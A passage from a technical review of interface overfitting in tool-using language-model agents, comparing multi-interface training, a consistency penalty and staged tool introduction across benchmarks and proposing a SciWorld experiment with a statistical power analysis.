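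The adapter helps by hiding the misleading name, and the CIPR agent still needs the adapter. On the explicit cost-and-speed test, with the tools in their usual order, the CIPR agent scored 60.5% with neutral names but only 28.7% with the original names, close to the standard agent's 29.6% with the original names. By this measure, CIPR did not reduce the model's preference for plain, natural names. Its training examples contained only neutral names, so the model had little opportunity to unlearn that preference.

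This attraction also differs slightly from interface overfitting. BFCL is separate from the training data, so the agent may never have seen religion.get_origin. It may instead be more likely to choose a name that doesn't end in "_1", as the untrained model seems to be.

The newer Qwen3.5-4B depends less on the adapter. Neutral names lowered the standard agent's mean from 76.4 to 73.4, while multi-interface training reached 79.7 and CIPR 80.7. Multi-interface training accounts for at least 3.3 points, or 6.3 if both agents see neutral names. Some of the benefit remains without the adapter. On RoTBench, which corrupts tool and parameter names, the Qwen3.5-4B agent under the original naming scheme scored 28.4% with standard training and 45.6% with multi-interface training.

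The penalty has had mixed results. On the same corrupted lists with neutral names, CIPR scored 39.7%, below the 49.0% for multi-interface training without the penalty. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer over many turns, the Qwen3.5-4B agent scored 66.7 after standard training and 57.3 after CIPR. The CIPR agent's score dropped less when the interface changed, but it was lower than the standard agent's both before and after the change. The samples are small, so the difference is uncertain, but CIPR may reduce performance on longer tasks.

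### A rename test on a two-tool agent

Tajdini and colleagues also tried to repair AgentLM-7B, the agent whose WebShop reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when they renamed search and click to find and press. They used the original agent as the teacher and trained a copy to make the same choices under neutral names and under further relabelled versions. The copy scored 76.0 with find and press without an adapter, although its training had not included those synonyms.

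This is the best evidence that training on varied interfaces remedies interface overfitting in the strict sense. The test renames tools the agent had trained on, and the repaired agent handles names it had not seen. WebShop has the same two actions before and after the repair, so the number of tools cannot explain the failure or the recovery, and staged introduction could hardly have reduced that number.

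One complication is that the original agent, with no repair, scored 75.7 through the adapter. This is surprising, because Gu and colleagues found that the same model scored only 2.4 when meaningless tokens replaced its action names. Perhaps the adapter passes on old calls such as click[delft], which PIPE rejects. The agent could then ignore the neutral names and still succeed. Counting the agent's old calls would settle the question. The result would not affect the copy's score of 76.0, which it achieved without the adapter.

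The second is the swapped-names test, in which the repaired agent still scored zero. Training with neutral names teaches an agent to handle new names, but the agent apparently still follows misleading ones.

### Confusable tools and position shortcuts

Tajdini and colleagues removed parts of CIPR one at a time to find out which ones matter. Without the twins, accuracy on the explicit cost-and-speed test fell from 53.6% to 48.1%. Replacing both the twins and the shuffling with one near-duplicate tool lowered it to 43.7%, below the 46.0% for standard training with neutral names.

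The results for each tool order help explain this. An agent that reads the prices should do equally well wherever the better tool appears.

| Training prompts | Better tool first | Worse tool first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added tools, fixed order (standard training) | 59.7 | 32.4 | 27.3 |
| One near-duplicate, fixed order | 70.8 | 16.5 | 54.3 |
| No added tools, shuffled | 36.3 | 59.9 | −23.6 |
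| A twin for every tool, shuffled | 60.5 | 46.9 | 13.6 |

A single near-duplicate doubled the standard agent's bias towards the first tool, probably because the duplicate always came after the original in training, so the agent could learn the shortcut of taking whichever came first. Shuffling alone reversed the bias. Only combining near-duplicates with shuffling brought the two scores reasonably close, presumably because the right tool could then appear anywhere and always had a near-duplicate.

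This agent relied on position less than the others did, even though twins double the number of tools in the prompt. If fewer tools led to fewer shortcuts, it should have relied on position more. The result is evidence against small candidate sets as a remedy, at least when the tools in them are easy to tell apart. It is weaker evidence against staged introduction, because a twin adds an option to the prompt without adding a new function for the agent to learn. A developer could introduce functions slowly and still give each one a twin from the start.

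The experiment also does not separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of their similarity. Adding the same number of unrelated tools would test whether a longer list is enough on its own. It probably is not, because unrelated tools are easy to reject.

The twins may work partly because they resemble the test. Some twins are described as slower, and half of the cost-and-speed tests require the agent to avoid a slower tool. For Qwen2.5-3B, CIPR's average gain over standard training with neutral names was about 10 points on the explicit speed tests and 5 on the explicit cost tests, compared with 14 on implicit speed and 4 on implicit cost. Qwen3.5-4B gained almost as much on implicit cost (19 points) as on implicit speed (23), so the larger model seems to have learned something more general about comparing descriptions.

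### Changes that remain hard

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes in their OpenAgent study. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. The interface stayed fixed throughout training, whether the model learned from trajectories or by reinforcement learning. They report each result as a share of the agent's accuracy with unchanged tools, and the table shows the average of their figures across the altered tools.

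| Change | Accuracy kept, trajectory fine-tuning | Accuracy kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym replaces a tool's name | 95% | 99% |
| A meaningless name replaces it | 79% | 94% |
| The familiar name stays but its description changes (the "semantic trap") | 61% | 75% |
| A tool returns nothing | 67% | 68% |
| The order in which tools depend on one another reverses | 48% | 48% |

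Synonyms did much less damage here than in WebShop. One reason is that each experiment changed one tool but scored all 880 test tasks, including those that never need that tool, so the loss on the affected tasks must have been larger.

An agent cannot handle most of the other changes by learning to ignore names. In the semantic trap, it has to notice that a tool it knows now does something else. In the reversal, it might have to find a phone number before looking up a location, although it learned to do these in the opposite order. Agents trained with reinforcement learning handled new names much better than those trained by imitation, but they did no better on the reversal.

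Lv and colleagues then tried a form of multi-interface training that they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. About 30% of the training data contained three kinds of changes: reworded tool names and documentation, unexpected feedback from tools, and fatal errors after which the agent should refuse to answer. The table compares the full method with a version that used only rewording. The semantic-trap and redirection columns show the share of accuracy lost after 800 training steps.

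| Training | Semantic trap | Redirection to a new tool | Refusals when a task is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories | 50.4% | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Reworded names and documentation only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 2.1% |
| All three kinds of change | 4.1% | 5.3% | 99.6% |

Rewording greatly helped the agent with the semantic trap, even though the trap was not in the training data. This suggests that the agent had learned to pay more attention to descriptions in general. Rewording helped much less when a tool returned a message naming its replacement, and it taught the agent almost nothing about refusing. The agent needed examples of unexpected feedback to learn to act on such messages, and examples of impossible tasks to learn to refuse.

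Rewording also helped when the tools' dependencies were reversed, cutting the loss from 28.0% to 10.6%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the original loss as 52%.

### How this compares with the evidence for staging

Confucius and TRUSTEE improved accuracy, but nobody tested the trained models with renamed tools. In at least two other cases, an agent failed after its tools changed, and a version retrained on varied interfaces did much better. The number of tools stayed the same in both cases, at two in WebShop and 12 in OpenAgent, so a developer can reduce interface dependence without reducing the number of tools.

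No published experiment appears to have compared staging with varied interfaces on the same agent, so the evidence for varied interfaces does not show that staging is useless. The largest agent trained on varied interfaces had 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the tests used single requests. The training also helps most with interface changes that resemble those it included, as the results for failed calls, speed and refusals illustrate.

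Multi-interface training also takes more resources than a staged schedule, which only rearranges existing data. It needs new names, believable twins and, for CIPR's second penalty, an extra group of attempts at every task. Renaming is easy to automate, so a developer with a small budget could start with that and with shuffling the tool list.

### Combining the two remedies

A developer could start with a few tools and vary their interfaces from the beginning. Suppose the first stage has web search, a calculator and a calendar. Each prompt would list these tools and a twin of each, in random order and under names that change between trajectories. The next stage would add more tools in the same way.

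This would give the agent a choice to make even in a stage with one tool. If that tool has a twin, the agent has to read both descriptions, because guessing succeeds only half the time. Staging would in turn limit how many tools the twins add to the prompt. A stage with three tools would grow to six, whereas a full list of 50 would grow to 100, which a small model might struggle to use at the start of training.

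The variation should begin in the first stage, because imitation can quickly make a model depend on names, as the semantic-trap losses after only 200 steps showed. A developer who trained on fixed names first and varied them later would have to undo that dependence, although the AgentLM repair suggests this is possible.

The new names need some care:

- A name must stay the same within a trajectory, and the software has to replace it everywhere, including in the teacher's reasoning and in error messages. Otherwise the agent sees calls to tools that its prompt does not list.
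- Neutral names alone are not enough if the finished agent will see real ones, as CIPR's score of 28.7% with the original names shows. The training data should include ordinary names and synonyms too.
- Some examples should give the more natural name to the worse tool, since training with neutral names did not teach AgentLM to cope with misleading ones. These should probably be a minority, because real names are usually informative and an agent that ignored them would lose useful evidence.

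The mixtures in ToolRL-DR and OpenAgent suggest changing between 30% and 50% of the examples. In OpenAgent, 30% worked better than 20% or 40%, but the differences were small and measured on a single model.

A curriculum could also increase the variation gradually. Zhou and colleagues mention robotics systems that widen the range of simulated conditions as the robot improves. For a tool-using agent, early examples might contain only synonyms and shuffled lists, and later ones might add meaningless names, twins and misleading names. Under this approach, the agent could have all its tools from the start. ToolRL-DR used a fixed mixture, so it offers no evidence on whether a gradual increase would work better.

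Varying tool names would be particularly useful when a curriculum introduces new tools late. If the software renames the earlier tools each time it replays a trajectory that uses them, the agent can practise using them without getting more practice with any one name.

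## How to test whether staging reduces interface dependence

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a growing set of tools and then renamed them. The closest is the set of TRUSTEE ablations, in which Tang and colleagues measured only accuracy. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied interface changes without staging. They rewrote the tools of a simulated environment in 31 equivalent ways and used software to check that every version led to the same underlying actions. They then compared agents trained on one version with agents trained on a mixture of seven.

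A direct test needs both a staged schedule and a rename test. The design below is a proposal, so it has no results yet.

### Choosing the environment and the stages

SciWorld is a good choice for this test because ordinary training on it creates a large interface dependence that staging could reduce. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B would suit the experiment because their dependence lasted through all eight epochs when Gu and colleagues trained them on SciWorld. Training on SciWorld alone excludes environments such as ALFWorld, which share some of its action names.

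In other environments, staging might have nothing to improve. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on their environment's ordinary tool names. Its success rate rose by 2 points with those names and by 3 points when each name had a prefix, as in climate_set_thermostat. By this test the training had created no new dependence, though adding a prefix is a mild change.

SciWorld's 26 actions could enter training in four stages:

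| Stage | Actions added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look around, go to, open, pick up, focus on | 5 |
| 2 | look at, look in, examine, inventory, put down, move, close | 12 |
| 3 | activate, deactivate, connect, disconnect, use, wait, wait1 | 19 |
| 4 | pour, mix, dunk, read, eat, flush, task | 26 |

### Making the early stages comparable

The main practical difficulty is that few SciWorld tasks can be completed with only the five actions available in stage 1. The average trajectory lasts about 20 rounds, and an experiment usually involves devices or liquids. If stage 1 used only the tasks that an agent can finish with those five actions, they would be shorter and easier than the rest. The schedule would then increase task difficulty as well as add actions, and a researcher could not tell which change had caused an effect.

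One solution is to train on single decisions instead of whole trajectories. The 2,120 SciWorld trajectories contain about 42,000 decisions, each made up of the history so far and the next command. Stage 1 would use every decision whose correct action is one of the first five, wherever it occurs in a trajectory, and the prompt would list only those five actions. Long and difficult tasks would then contribute to every stage.

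An agent can still learn about an action too early from the history. In stage 1, for example, the history might include an earlier "pour" command even though the agent's prompt does not list pour. The software could replace such commands with a neutral note that a helper acted, and remove the verb from the observation that follows.

Some decisions will still be harder than others, since it is probably easier to predict when to open a door than when to mix two liquids. The researcher should compare the stages on length of history and on the untrained model's error rate. Grouping the actions differently in each training run, so that liquids sometimes come first, would also help, because differences in difficulty between the groups would tend to average out.

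A simpler pilot could keep each trajectory whole and omit from the prompt any actions that the trajectory does not use. This would test only the effect of smaller candidate sets, because the agent would still train on all 26 actions from the beginning.

### Six ways to train the agent

The full experiment has six arms, or training conditions:

| Arm | Training | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
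|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | every prompt lists 26 actions | the untrained model | the effect of ordinary training |
| Staged | lists of 5, 12, 19 and then 26 actions | Shuffled | the effect of the order |
| Shuffled | the same prompts as Staged, in random order | All at once | the effect of shorter lists |
| Reversed | the same prompts as Staged, from 26 actions down to 5 | Staged | whether it matters that the lists grow |
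| Varied names | All at once, with names that change between examples | All at once | the effect of varying the names |
| Varied names, staged | Staged, with names that change between examples | Varied names | whether staging helps when names already vary |

All six arms would end with a short phase in which every prompt lists all 26 actions. Otherwise the Reversed agent would be tested right after training on prompts that list only five actions, and a poor score might only reflect a lack of recent training on long lists.

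A developer might care most about how the Staged arm compares with the All at once arm, but that comparison combines the effect of order with the effect of shorter tool lists, so the test includes the Shuffled arm to separate them.

The Varied names arm also checks whether the experiment can detect an improvement. Training on varied names has reduced rename drops before, as when Tajdini and colleagues repaired AgentLM-7B. If it made no difference here, a failure of staging would be hard to interpret.

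The last arm is necessary because the effects of two helpful changes may not add together. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether the training data covered the relevant tasks and whether it used the new interface. Combining the two gave 17.6 points less than the sum of their separate effects. A researcher with a limited budget could start with the All at once, Staged, Shuffled and Varied names arms.

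### What to hold equal

- **Practice with each action.** Every arm should use the same decisions the same number of times. If that number is four, a decision with a stage 1 action could appear once per stage, and one with a stage 4 action four times in the last stage. The other arms would use the same collection in a different order or with different lists.
- **Training tokens.** A list of five actions makes a shorter prompt than a list of 26, so total tokens will differ between arms. The researcher should equalise the number of updates and the number of tokens the model learns to produce.
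- **Wording.** All six arms should use the same edited histories, including the notes about a helper. Wording can matter a great deal. With 500 training examples, Liu and colleagues got an average success rate of 68.0% when the requests were in colloquial language and 44.7% when they followed a template.
- **Learning rate.** This number sets the size of each update. Gu and colleagues raised it over the first tenth of training and then lowered it along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, the rate is at 18% of its peak when the last quarter of training begins, and averages 6% over that quarter. A staged agent would learn its last seven actions almost entirely from tiny updates. A constant rate after the initial rise avoids this.

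The researcher should also save a checkpoint after each stage, so that it is possible to compare agents with the same original score.

### What to measure

The main outcomes are the scores with original names, synonyms and meaningless tokens, and the rename drops calculated from them. IR and legacy calls show whether the agent still favours the old names. The researcher should also record the share of tasks in which the agent tries an old name at least once, since an agent that corrects itself quickly makes few legacy calls even if it always starts with the old name.

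The test should use several sets of synonyms in case one is unusual. For example, Gu and colleagues replaced "open" with "unseal", which few people would say of a door. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a test that gives generic arithmetic tools new names from fields such as finance and healthcare (one becomes normalize_reading) and also renames their arguments. None of the test names should appear in training, and the meaningless tokens should have a different form from any used in the varied-name arms.

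The researcher could also rerun the renamed tasks with software that accepts the old names. Liu and colleagues did this for an interface that merged all of a domain's tools into one. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by 38 points when the software executed calls in the wrong form, mostly calls to the original tools. If this restores most of an agent's lost score, the agent knew what to do but wrote the old name, and if it restores little, the renaming caused some other problem.

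WebShop is suitable for testing agents on unseen tools because it has 200 test tasks and shares no action names with SciWorld. TextCraft is less suitable because it and SciWorld both have an action called inventory.

The researcher can test whether staged agents neglect the actions they learned last by counting how often each arm uses those actions on tasks that need them. Renaming the actions from one stage at a time would also show whether any benefit of staging is limited to actions learned early or late.

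### How many test tasks

If two agents each succeed on about a share p of n tasks, and the results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is

1.96 √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If the success rate is 0.6, the margin is about 10 points with 200 tasks and 30 points with 20. These margins are upper limits for SciWorld, because it gives partial credit, which makes scores vary less than pass-or-fail scores with the same average.

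The experiment has to compare two rename drops, which involves four scores: two agents, each with original and new names. The margin is then

1.96 √(4p(1 − p)/n),

or about 14 points with 200 tasks. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,500 tasks per condition.

Giving every agent the same tasks under every set of names reduces the number of tasks required, because a hard task tends to lower all four scores together. If the correlation between any two scores on the same task is ρ, that number is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 1,500 tasks to about 750. Tajdini and colleagues used the same 2,501 requests for every interface change, which kept the margin on each agent's average loss to 1.5 points or less.

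With a margin of error of 5 points, the experiment would detect a real 5-point difference only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researcher needs about 3,000 tasks per condition, or 1,500 with a correlation of 0.5.

Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer tasks. If staging halved the average SciWorld loss of 26 points, 450 tasks would be enough to detect the change 80% of the time, or about 220 with a correlation of 0.5. The existing test set has 200 tasks, which is probably enough to detect a halving but not a modest improvement.

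### How many training runs

More test tasks do not help if training gives different results each time. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B three times on one mixture of interfaces, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models had success rates of 60%, 70% and 81% with the ordinary tools. With another mixture, four runs ranged from 42% to 84%. When the same model was tested repeatedly, its success rate had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points.

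The standard deviation of the first three runs is about 10.5 points. With that much variation and five runs per arm, the margin of error on the difference between two arms' average scores would be about 15 points, however many test tasks there were. With only one run per arm, a useless schedule could easily look effective.

Rename drops may vary less than scores, because a poor run can lower the original and renamed scores together. The researcher could check this by training the All at once agent several times before starting the other arms. If the drops have a standard deviation of 4 points, five runs per arm would give a margin of about 6 points. The researcher should calculate one drop per run and use those drops to compare the arms, because 1,500 tasks attempted by one agent are evidence about only one training run.

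Running each of the six arms five times takes 30 runs per model, which is feasible for a small model. Liu and colleagues completed 36 training runs for their study of combined changes. Reporting every planned run, as they did, instead of selecting the best ones is also important here.

The six arms form 15 pairs, each with several outcomes, so some differences will look significant by chance. The researcher should name one main comparison in advance, preferably the difference in rename drop between Staged and Shuffled.

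A positive result would also need to be repeated in a second environment, such as ALFWorld, because the ranking of training methods can change with the test tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained agents for airline tasks, fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning alone by 39.6 points on tasks they had generated, but trailed it by 9.7 points on the airline tasks of τ²-bench.

### How to read the results

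The size of the drop can be misleading without the scores used to calculate it. The following table uses invented numbers to show possible results for the Staged arm, with the Shuffled arm in the first row for comparison.

| Original score | Renamed score | Drop | Tasks in which the agent tries an old name | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 58 | 26 | 90% | Shuffled arm, for comparison |
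| 84 | 72 | 12 | 35% | staging reduced the dependence |
| 84 | 72 | 12 | 90% | the agent still starts with old names but recovers better |
| 90 | 64 | 26 | 90% | the agent is better at the tasks and just as dependent |
| 70 | 56 | 14 | 90% | the drop is smaller only because the original score is lower |
| 90 | 60 | 30 | 90% | the drop is larger, but the agent is better with both sets of names |

The fifth row is the easiest to mistake for a success, because the drop has almost halved even though the agent does worse with either set of names. Tajdini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The standard agent scored 76.0 on the original interface and an average of 73.4 on changed ones. The agent trained with CIPR, their consistency penalty, scored 68.0 and 71.9, so it had no drop but scored lower than the standard agent on both. With only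 50 tasks, these differences are uncertain.

The last row also matches a real result. Standard training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the original interface by 9.6 points and its average on changed interfaces by 6.7, so the gap grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points. A staged schedule should count as an improvement only if the score on the renamed interface rises, and as a reduction in dependence only if the gap also shrinks.

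The other arms help explain a good result. If Staged and Shuffled do equally well and both beat All at once, the shorter lists are responsible, and developers can introduce the tools in any order. If Staged and Reversed both beat Shuffled, the benefit comes from training in blocks, whether the lists grow or shrink. If the agent improves with synonyms but not with tokens, that would suggest it still relies more on the meaning of the names than on the descriptions.

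If staging appears to make no difference, the margin of error determines what a developer can conclude. An estimated effect of 0 makes a large benefit unlikely if the margin is 4 points, but with a margin of 14 points, staging could still remove half of the drop.
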